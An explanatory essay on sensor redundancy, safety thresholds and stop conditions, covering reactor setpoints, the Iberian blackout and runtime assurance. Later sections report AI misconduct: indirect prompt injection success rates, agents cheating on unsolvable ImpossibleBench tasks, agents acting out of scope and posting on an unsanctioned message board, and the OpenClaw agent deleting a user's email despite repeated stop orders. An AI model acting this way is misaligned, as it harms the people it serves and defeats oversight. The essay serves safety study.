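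Suppose two of three thermometers correctly show 26.8 °C and 27.1 °C. If the third shows 6 °C, the median is 26.8 °C, and if it shows 60 °C, the median is 27.1 °C. The average would be 20.0 °C in the first case and 38.0 °C in the second.

With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is faulty but not which one. The redesigned 737 MAX compares two angle-of-attack sensors, so it switches MCAS off when they disagree. EASA pushed for a third source of angle-of-attack data, probably calculated from other instruments, and Boeing agreed to introduce one on the 737-10, according to Aviation Week.

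In most machines, the sensors measure different things, so a controller can't simply take the median of their readings. A system is observable if its readings over time, together with a model of how it behaves, are enough to work out its state. It is k-sparse observable if this remains true after removing any k sensors. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the exact state of a linear system without noise can be recovered despite any s false sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

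To see why this is enough, suppose two states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that some group of at most s sensors is false. At least p − 2s of the p sensors are in neither group, and their readings fit both states. If any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. When every sensor measures the whole state, one remaining sensor is enough, so the rule again requires 2s + 1 sensors. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out that no method can guarantee the right answer if half or more of the sensors are false, because different states can then produce the same readings.

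A system with many sensors may still be unable to detect a false reading. If a vehicle has one position sensor and six speed sensors, the speed sensors show only how far it has moved, not where it started. If the position sensor is always wrong by 100 metres, every reading still fits the model. Checking a large system for such gaps can also be slow. If three of 20 sensors may be false, an engineer who tests every case has to remove each of the 38,760 possible groups of six.

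### When sensors fail together

These results hold only if the number of false sensors stays within a limit, but they give no reason to expect that it will. Engineers often justify the limit by assuming that sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three thermometers has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. A one in 10,000 chance of an event that makes all of them wrong, such as a bad software update, raises the total to about 103 in a million. With five thermometers it would still be about 100 in a million, because the extra ones don't protect against the shared cause.

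The Lion Air crash involved several shared failures of this kind. Each angle-of-attack sensor contains two devices that separately measure the position of its vane, but KNKT found that one wrongly set switch on the calibration equipment could have made both wrong. During the flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. The radar screen showed the altitude that the aircraft was transmitting, so it was not an independent check.

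Backups can also depend on the system they are meant to replace. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that severe interference with satellite navigation has disrupted the flights that check the calibration of ground beacons. Similarly, a third angle-of-attack value is useful only if its inputs are independent of the two sensors. The 737 MAX uses the measured angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so a sensor error could also affect an estimate based on those figures.

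Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail from the same cause than identical ones. Designers also need to trace where each reading comes from, including who calibrated the sensor, which network carries its data and which other readings were used to calculate the reading.

### Instructions hidden in text

AI agents learn about the world largely by reading web pages, emails, documents and files. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of these, hoping the agent will obey it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent, only the ability to place text somewhere the agent will read it.

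A false reading of 6 °C can give a cooling controller the wrong temperature for the hall, but it can't change the target, because the controller stores the target separately. A language model agent receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and nothing in that format reliably separates commands from data. A false input can therefore change the agent's goal as well as its information about the world.

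How often such attacks succeed depends on the agent and the test. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026) reports success rates from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2. Both models already have successors. *INFUSE* (October 2026) tested more models, including several older ones, without added defences. An AI judge counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%. The attacks also made agents worse at their assigned tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge's usefulness score fell from 77.5% to 62.6%.

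*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with lower success rates, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success was harder because the agent had to both take a harmful action and conceal it, but easier because participants could see the whole conversation.

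Even a 0.5% chance of success per attempt is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a supervisor might notice them, so this figure is only an illustration.

These comparisons suggest that a model's training is an important defence. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, changing the software around the model made little difference. GPT-5.2's rate was 66.2% in one framework and 65.0% in another, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 9.5% and 12.5%. The competition's organisers also found that model family and training method mattered more than general capability. But a low rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. The openly available model OSS-120B had a rate of 30.9%, lower than the GPT models' rates, because it could handle less text at once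 and missed some of the hidden instructions.

Asking several models to vote offers less protection than the median result might suggest. In the competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. The models share weaknesses, so they do not behave like independent sensors.

Another defence is to separate the two channels. One component reads the untrusted text and may return only a value of a fixed type, such as a date or an amount of money. A second component, which never sees the text, follows the user's instructions and chooses the actions. A hidden sentence therefore can't give the second component a command. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can no longer carry out a request like "do what this email asks". The text can also still contain a false date or amount, so an agent that pays invoices would need to check the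 amount against a source that the sender doesn't control, such as the company's purchase order.

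## Where to set a threshold

Even with a reliable thermometer, the company must start protecting the servers before the air reaches the 32 °C limit, because the hall keeps warming while the protection takes effect and the reading may be slightly low. The threshold should therefore be below the limit, but not so low that ordinary fluctuations keep shutting the hall down.

### How nuclear engineers do it

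US regulations require a reactor's automatic protection to correct an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit, as the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) explains. The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors. Arnholt (2011), in *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report*, sets out the calculation for a reactor that the company Babcock & Wilcox was designing. For a quantity that is dangerous when it is too high, such as pressure, engineers start from the harm and work back towards normal operation:

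1. The *safety limit* is the value that the reactor must not exceed, because the barriers that hold in radioactive material might fail beyond it.
2. The *analytical limit* is the value at which the safety analysis assumes that protection starts. It is lower than the safety limit because instruments take time to respond, control rods take time to enter the core, and the analysis may contain errors.
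3. The *limiting trip setpoint* is the analytical limit minus the error that the instruments might have. A trip is the automatic triggering of a protective response.
4. The *nominal trip setpoint* is the value that technicians actually set. It is lower again, by a margin that engineers choose.

The nominal trip setpoint must be some distance above the top of the normal operating range. Without this operating margin, noise and routine fluctuations would trip the reactor.

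In Arnholt's sample calculation, the analytical limit for a pressure is 1,047.0 pounds per square inch (psi). Subtracting 31.4 psi for possible instrument error gives a limiting trip setpoint of 1,015.6 psi. Subtracting a further margin of 55 psi gives a nominal setpoint of 960.6 psi.

The margin is the larger of the two subtractions and has less calculation behind it. Arnholt calls it discretionary and justifies it by rounding errors and the avoidance of unnecessary trips. The second reason is odd, because subtracting a margin moves the setpoint closer to normal operation and makes unnecessary trips more likely. Arnholt accepts that the margin may have to shrink to zero if the setpoint is already very close to the normal operating point.

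### The threshold for the server hall

Suppose the protective response is to shut down the servers, and the hall keeps warming for three minutes after the air crosses the threshold. At 0.5 °C a minute, the air warms by another 1.5 °C, so protection must start by the time the true temperature is 30.5 °C, the hall's analytical limit.

The thermometer has three possible errors. It is accurate to within 0.5 °C, it may have drifted by 0.3 °C since its last calibration, and the instrument that technicians used to calibrate it may have been wrong by 0.2 °C. These add up to 1.0 °C, but all three would have to be at their worst, in the same direction, at the same time. If the errors are independent, this is unlikely. Engineers then combine them by the root sum of squares, because the variances of independent errors add up:

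√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.38 ≈ 0.62

The threshold is therefore:

32 − 1.5 − 0.62 ≈ 29.9 °C

The exact result is 29.88 °C. If the control panel accepts only one decimal place, the company should enter 29.8, because rounding up to 29.9 would use part of the allowance.

Under the industry standard that the NRC endorses, engineers should choose each random error bound so that, with 95% confidence, it covers 95% of the errors. If they have too little data for that, they must use a bounding estimate and document their reasons for it. Even with a 95% bound, the thermometer will read more than 0.62 °C too low about one time in 40 if the combined error follows the normal distribution.

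An error that always points the same way should be corrected in the reading or subtracted in full from the threshold, not put under the square root. If the thermometer hangs in a draught and always reads 0.4 °C low, subtracting the full 0.4 °C gives a threshold of about 29.5 °C. Errors with a common cause should be added together before they go under the square root. If the drift and the calibration error came from the same fault, their sum would be 0.5 °C, and combining this with the other 0.5 °C would give a total of 0.71 °C.

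Squaring also makes the largest error dominate the total. Arnholt's 31.4 psi combines seven errors, and the largest, 27.5 psi for the instrument's surroundings, accounts for about three-quarters of the sum of squares. Leaving out the five smallest would only reduce the total to 30.7 psi. In the server hall, a thermometer twice as accurate would reduce the total error from 0.62 to 0.44 °C, while a perfect calibration instrument would only reduce it to 0.58 °C.

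This allowance covers only ordinary inaccuracy, not a falsified reading or a badly miscalibrated sensor.

### When no threshold works

Suppose the company fills the hall with denser equipment, and the air now warms by 2 °C a minute without cooling. In three minutes it warms by 6 °C, so the threshold becomes:

32 − 6 − 0.62 ≈ 25.4 °C

The servers normally receive air at up to 27 °C, so this threshold would shut them down on an ordinary day. With a threshold above 27 °C, the air could pass 32 °C before the shutdown took effect, so no threshold both protects the servers and lets them run.

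The company has to change something else. If it shortens the delay from three minutes to about 1.7 minutes, the threshold rises to 28 °C, one degree above normal operation. It could also run the hall at 24 °C, which uses more electricity, or install fewer servers. The calculation is useful because the problem wouldn't show in daily operation until the cooling first failed.

### Drift

An allowance for drift is valid only if someone checks how far the instrument has drifted. Technicians at a nuclear plant regularly measure the value at which each trip actually occurs, called the as-found value. In Arnholt's example, they set the trip at 960.6 psi and accept anything up to 975.7 psi at the next test. This upper limit, the *allowable value*, leaves 15.1 psi for errors that can show up in a test, mainly drift. If the as-found value is above the limit, engineers must assess whether the instrument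 still works.

According to the NRC, plants have had operational problems because their designers didn't allow enough for drift or changing conditions. Many older plants also set their allowable values without a consistent analysis. NRC guidance now sets an acceptable band on both sides of an instrument's setting. A trip that has drifted too far in the safe direction can therefore fail too, because the drift shows that the instrument isn't behaving as expected.

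A larger estimate of drift is safer for calculating the threshold because it moves the threshold further from the limit, but technicians testing the instrument are safer using a smaller estimate, since a generous tolerance can hide a failing instrument.

Engineers have also disagreed about how drift builds up. The NRC describes an instrument whose maker specifies drift of 0.25% per six months. Technicians calibrate it every 24 months, so drift builds up over four periods. The total is 1% if the drift continues in one direction, or 0.5% by the root sum of squares if each period's drift is independent. Arnholt assumes that drift is random and uses the root sum of squares.

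For the server hall, suppose the 0.3 °C drift figure covers six months and the company calibrates every two years. The first method gives 1.2 °C of drift and a threshold of about 29.2 °C, and the second gives 0.6 °C and about 29.7 °C. Past test results can show which method is more accurate for a given type of thermometer.

### Time delays and reset values

A noisy sensor's reading can briefly cross a threshold when nothing is wrong. To ignore such spikes, a designer can require the reading to stay above the threshold for a set time before the protection acts. This wait adds to the delay in the calculation. If the company requires 30 seconds, the hall warms by another 0.25 °C, so the threshold has to fall to about 29.6 °C. In the hall that warms by 2 °C a minute, the threshold would have to fall by 1 °C for the same wait.

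Protection also needs a rule for when to switch off again. Suppose emergency fans start at 29.9 °C and stop as soon as the reading is lower. The fans cool the air slightly and stop, the air warms up, and they start again, perhaps several times a minute. A separate reset value prevents this. If the fans run until the air is down to 28.5 °C, the hall then takes almost three minutes to warm back to the threshold at 0.5 °C a minute. A lower reset value means fewer restarts but longer runs. (Whether a full shutdown should ever reset by itself is a matter for the conditions for stopping.)

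### The cost of stopping and of not stopping

The derivation gives about 29.9 °C as the highest threshold that protects the servers, and normal operation rules out anything below 27 °C. The choice within that range depends on how harmful a false stop would be compared with a late one. A lower threshold leaves more margin for surprises, such as unusually fast warming, but causes more false stops.

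Let F be the cost of a false stop, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that harm will follow if the controller carries on. A stop is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of carrying on is p × M. Stopping is cheaper when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false stop costs the company $1,000 in interrupted work (F) and a missed stop costs $100,000 in ruined servers (M). The controller should then stop when the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 0.99%, which means it should stop even when there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong.

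This rule assumes that a justified stop causes no loss and always prevents the harm. If every stop instead causes a loss of F and prevents the harm only half the time, the controller should stop only when p is above 2F/M, or 2%.

### Why rare hazards defeat good detectors

A controller cannot observe p directly. It usually has an alarm, and the meaning of the alarm depends on how common the hazard is. Suppose a dangerous cooling fault is present in one hour out of 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of such faults but also gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. In a million hours there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 hours produce 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore:

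99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

This is just below 0.99%, the level above which stopping saves money. If the company stopped at every alarm, it would pay 9,999F for false stops and save 99M, which is 9,900F.

A detector that never missed a fault would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from normal hours. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| Detector | Alarms in a million hours | Chance that an alarm is real |
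|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, false alarms in 1% of normal hours | 10,098 | 0.98% |
| Catches 100%, false alarms in 1% | 10,099 | 0.99% |
| Catches 99%, false alarms in 0.1% | 1,099 | 9.0% |
| Two of the first kind, and both must sound | 198 | 49.5% |

The last row assumes that the two detectors fail independently, which is often untrue. Requiring both to sound also raises the share of missed faults from 1% to about 2%. Even when an alarm doesn't justify a shutdown, it may be worth asking a person to look.

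### Who decides what a mistake costs

No sensor measures F or M, so people have to supply them. When engineers choose a margin by judgement, as in the reactor example, they are weighing F against M without writing either down. Boeing's "major" rating for an unintended MCAS activation was a similar judgement about M.

People disagree about F and M for several reasons. False stops are frequent, so the company can read their cost from its records. Disasters are rare and leave few records, and M may include injuries or lost trust, which have no market price. The people who pay for false stops are often not the ones a disaster would harm. F can also rise as false stops accumulate, because staff who see many of them may start to override the protection.

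These disagreements can change the decision even when everyone accepts the same probability. The company thinks M is 100 times F. If its insurer thinks M is 1,000 times F, the insurer's stopping point is 0.1%, and it would want the hall to shut down at every alarm from the first detector, while the company would not.

The best threshold also depends on whose losses count. If a solar plant disconnects from the grid unnecessarily, its owner loses a few minutes of sales. If it stays connected when the voltage is too high, the owner may lose expensive equipment, so a low threshold suits the owner. But the grid may need the plant just when it disconnects, and other people bear that loss.

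### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and 55 million people lost power (Bialek, 2026). The *Expert Panel Final Report* (March 2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel found no single root cause, but thresholds contributed in several ways.

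Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Voltage falls where equipment absorbs reactive power and rises where equipment supplies it. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power, so a grid tends towards high voltage when its load is light.

Europe's common rules keep 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV in transient conditions but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some generators and zero for others.

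In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage, though it was still below 420 kV at 12:32. The rest took about a minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
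| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

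Each disconnection made the next one more likely. Renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose. The higher voltage then tripped other plants. Rooftop solar panels also switched off, which changed power flows and raised the voltage further. Operators could absorb reactive power with large coils called shunt reactors, but they had to connect the coils by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

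Some plants disconnected when the rules required them to stay on. The panel found overvoltage thresholds set below the required values, and trips with no time delay, which allowed even a brief spike to disconnect a plant. The trade site Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the requirements, and that some plants measured voltage away from their grid connection. But T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the later trips. It is therefore unclear how much correct settings would have slowed the cascade. With a margin of 5 kV or less, plants that followed the rules could also have disconnected soon afterwards. There is clearer evidence for larger reserves of reactive power, which the panel's simulations show could have prevented the collapse.

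A voltage can also be acceptable in one place and too high in another. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes how rapid changes on the 400 kV side of transformers caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side. This tripped substations that connect renewable plants to the grid. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, reports an earlier example from the same morning, when two railway transformers tripped on their 55 kV side although the transmission voltage was within range. Red Eléctrica suggests that the transformers' owner had adjusted them too slowly, but it has an interest in that explanation because it runs the grid.

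Another threshold had too long a delay to register the overvoltage that led to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a passage from the final report about Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16. The scale is meant to classify incidents, not stop them, but anyone using it to look for early signs of trouble would have missed this kind of event.

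When generation is too low, frequency falls, and the grid's last defence is automatic equipment that disconnects customers to restore the balance. This time the equipment worked as designed but did not help, because the underlying problem was high voltage. EPRI notes that disconnecting customers can make overvoltage worse, so a response that protects frequency may push voltage further past its threshold.

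### Thresholds that interact

The server hall could fail in the same way. Suppose five cooling units share a load of 100, so each carries 20, and each switches itself off above a load limit to protect its motor. If one unit breaks down, the other four must carry 25 each. They keep running if the limit is 26, but if it is 24, all four switch off and the hall has no cooling.

Lowering the cut-out from 26 to 24 protects each motor better but makes the hall less safe. An engineer who examined one unit at a time would miss the problem, because each unit would work correctly.

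Identical thresholds can also make backup equipment useless. On 18 May 2025, North Macedonia had a blackout after its grid ran above 420 kV. According to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026), lightly loaded lines had raised the voltage, and the overvoltage tripped every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks. One transformer can't take over from another if the same high voltage disconnects them both.

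One remedy is to forbid settings that disconnect devices too early. NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators* (2026), a North American standard, is intended to keep generators connected during defined disturbances. A generator's threshold then has a lower bound set by the grid's needs and an upper bound set by what the generator can withstand. If the lower bound is above the upper one, no setting is acceptable, and either the owner needs stronger equipment or the operator needs to keep the grid's voltage in a narrower range. The Iberian panel recommended that Spain keep its grid voltage at or below 420 kV, which would leave a margin of at least 15 kV before generators may disconnect.

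Another remedy is to reduce the load before the next device trips. In the hall with cut-outs at 24, suspending 5% of the computing work would bring the four remaining units down to 23.75 each. A short delay on each cut-out could give the controller time to do this, if the motors can tolerate the overload for that long.

Rules for settings work only if someone checks the actual devices. The Iberian panel recommended that grid operators verify protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even those that cause no trouble. According to EPRI, overvoltage had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before April 2025, so such checks might have found some of the wrong settings earlier.

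Thresholds can also conflict within a single controller. The safety filter described earlier lets the air drift up towards 32 °C, so it would conflict with the shutdown at 29.9 °C if the company used both. If the air starts at 27 °C and no cooling is proposed, the filter lets it reach 29.9 °C after about nine minutes, and the servers shut down even though the filter is working as designed. The company would have to give the filter a lower limit, such as 29 °C, to keep the air below the shutdown threshold.

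## Conditions for stopping

A stop condition needs a threshold, a safe state, and a way to reach that state that still works when the threshold is crossed. In the server hall, a threshold such as 29.9 °C determines when protection starts. The safe state is to have the servers off, because they then produce no heat. Switching off only the cooling controller would be dangerous if the cooling stopped with it. The shutdown procedure turns the servers off, but it can't work if its commands travel over a network that the same fault has cut.

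### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers often cannot prove that a complex controller will always behave safely, especially if it learned its behaviour from data. Runtime assurance works around this by putting simpler, better-tested parts next to it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. The best known is the computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex design, which works as follows:

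1. A *primary controller* does the work. It may be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A *monitor* watches the system and predicts whether it is about to breach a limit.
3. A *backup controller* continuously computes a simple response that would keep the system safe.
4. A *switch* passes on the primary controller's commands until the monitor predicts a breach, and then passes on the backup's commands instead.

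The safety filter described earlier is also a form of runtime assurance. It changes a command as little as possible, whereas Simplex replaces the whole controller. In both cases, the proof of safety doesn't depend on the primary controller, so it gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after each update.

In the server hall, the backup could be a thermostat that runs all the cooling at full power. If the equipment takes two minutes to reach full power and the hall warms by 1 °C in that time, the thermostat must take over by 28.9 °C, or the air will reach 29.9 °C and the servers will shut down. The shutdown remains a last resort in case the cooling equipment has failed.

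Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which the primary controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times over the radio. Auto GCAS, a system that predicts collisions with the ground, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

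### The last moment to brake

The switch must act while the backup can still recover, which may be long before anything has gone visibly wrong. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, and they start to work half a second after the trigger. With speed v, lag t and braking a, the distance it needs is:

v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

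If the trigger comes at 40 m, the car covers 10 m during the lag and has 30 m left for braking. It hits the obstacle at:

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = √100 = 10 m/s

Triggering at 45 m would still mean an impact at about 7 m/s, because brakes remove most of the speed in the last few metres.

Where to set the trigger also depends on what the backup can do. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 90 m to stop, so with a trigger at 50 m it crashes at about 14 m/s. If the monitor checks the distance only once a second, the car may travel another 20 m past the trigger point before the next check.

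A formula like this lets designers work out the recoverable states in advance. For more complicated machines, the monitor can instead simulate the backup while the system runs. Before each step, it predicts the system's next state and simulates the backup from there. If the simulation ends in a safe state without a breach, the primary controller may act. If not, the system carries out the last backup plan that passed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this approach works better in changing surroundings, but long simulated manoeuvres are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

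Switching too early can also cause problems. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. Its developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not bother an alert pilot.

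A backup can do harm if it acts on false data, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. If the navigation system were faulty, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It is therefore designed not to act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, even though this leaves the pilot unprotected.

A backup controller, like the emergency fans, needs a rule for when to switch off again. If it has shut down the servers, the rule should require a person to reset the system. The air cools once the servers are off, even if nobody has repaired the fault, so an automatic restart could heat the hall again.

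### Which state is safe

A ground vehicle can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air. Hobbs and colleagues give circling as a safe state for such aircraft and certain orbits as safe states for spacecraft. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so people have limited time to decide what to do.

A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, gave its cars two main responses to a collision, according to a recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software either pulled the car over out of traffic or kept it stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

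On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The Cruise car classified the impact as a side collision and then pulled over with her still beneath it, dragging her 20 feet, as Fortune (2024) reports. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the car had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three later errors that led the car to move on instead of making an emergency stop: it failed to detect where the woman was, and misjudged both which part of it had hit her and its own position.

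The car had already stopped in a state that was safe enough to hold, but it moved again because its state estimate was wrong. Pulling over may be right after most side impacts, but a car's information about its surroundings is also least reliable after a collision. A more cautious rule would keep the car still unless it had positive evidence that nobody was underneath or in its way, though more cars would then block traffic after minor bumps.

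### Finished, hopeless or out of scope

A controller may also need to stop when there is no danger, because it has finished its task, cannot finish it, or could finish it only by doing something prohibited.

A controller needs a test for when it has finished, and an objective to "maximise" something doesn't provide one. If the company asks its controller to search for efficient settings, it could set the search to end after 50 trials, or once ten trials in a row have saved less than 1 kWh. A hopeless task is harder to recognise than a finished one, because the next attempt might always work.

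*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects results from recent tests of whether AI agents stop when they should. One test, FeasiGen, removes a tool that the task requires. On 1,036 such tasks, nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. Another, HopRefusalBench, tests agents that search for information in several linked steps, with a limit of eight searches. The best of ten models halted correctly 42.9% of the time. Searching also made agents abandon 20.4% to 67.3% of the refusals they had initially got right.

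An agent that always gave up would score perfectly on impossible tasks, so a low rate of carrying on doesn't by itself show that an agent stops when it should. AgentAbstain, another benchmark in Bouke's collection, addresses this by pairing tasks that an agent should attempt with versions it should decline.

Giving agents an explicit way to stop can reduce cheating. On one set of ImpossibleBench's unsolvable programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, but in only 9% when it could flag a task for a person instead. The benchmark did not separately record how often the model used this option, so it is unclear exactly why cheating fell.

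### Measuring stopping and overstepping together

Bouke argues that researchers should measure safe stopping and out-of-scope action in the same runs, because each affects how often the other happens. Suppose that on every attempt an agent has a probability s of completing the task, g of stopping safely and e of taking an effective out-of-scope action. Otherwise it tries again. With h = s + g + e, the probability of an out-of-scope action within K attempts is:

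(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

If the task is impossible, s is zero. The table shows what happens when e is 1% per attempt:

| Chance of stopping safely, per attempt | Out-of-scope action within 100 attempts | With unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 9% | 10% | 10% |

All three agents are equally likely to overstep on any given attempt, but the one that never gives up makes many more attempts. A test that counted only out-of-scope actions would wrongly make it look more inclined to break rules.

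An enforced limit on attempts also reduces the risk. A limit of five keeps the chance of overstepping just under 5% for the agent that never stops by itself. But with 20 independent agents making five attempts each, the chance that at least one oversteps is back to 63%. The limit also cuts off some tasks that a sixth attempt would have solved.

Bouke divides e into two factors: the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that its environment allows the attempt to succeed. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in 41%. Training might reduce how often the agent makes such attempts, and tighter permissions might reduce how often they succeed.

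Few evaluations record enough to separate these effects. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, 87 recorded out-of-scope actions or violations of the specification, 26 treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right, and 20 did both. Seventy-nine of the 102 did not distinguish an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed.

Real incidents fit the argument reasonably well. Bouke reviewed 22 incidents and found that in 13 the agent carried on instead of stopping, while five reports did not mention stopping. At least six incidents involved tasks that agents could not complete within their permitted scope. In OpenAI's evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. If both figures refer to the same set of tasks, an unsolved task was about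 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The formula assumes that the probabilities stay the same on every attempt, but an agent that has failed 50 times may behave differently from one that has just started. Bouke's counts also involve judgement. When a second reader classified the incidents independently, the two agreed in 77% of cases on whether the agent had stopped, but in only 55% on whether the task was feasible.

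An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once tried to abort its task, but the abort command was misconfigured and failed. The model tried to give up seven more times. Reporting only that the agent "did not stop" would blame the model for a fault in the stopping mechanism.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of an AI agent called OpenClaw. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her email inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting email anyway.

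Yue's screenshots show her typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed its processes. The agent later wrote that it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

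Yue believes the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a summary. Yue said the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

Nobody appears to have confirmed this independently, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as reported by Yue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is only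 weak evidence against her diagnosis, because her question repeated the instruction.

The stop commands may have failed for a simpler reason. Other users told Yue that OpenClaw aborts its work when it receives the single word "stop", and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* notes that she had typed only variations of it. If they are right, OpenClaw had a stop command, but it worked only if a frightened user typed that exact word.

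### Instructions lost in summaries

Yue's account prompted a controlled test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a simulated inbox, asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until instructed. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion:

| Condition | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
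|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

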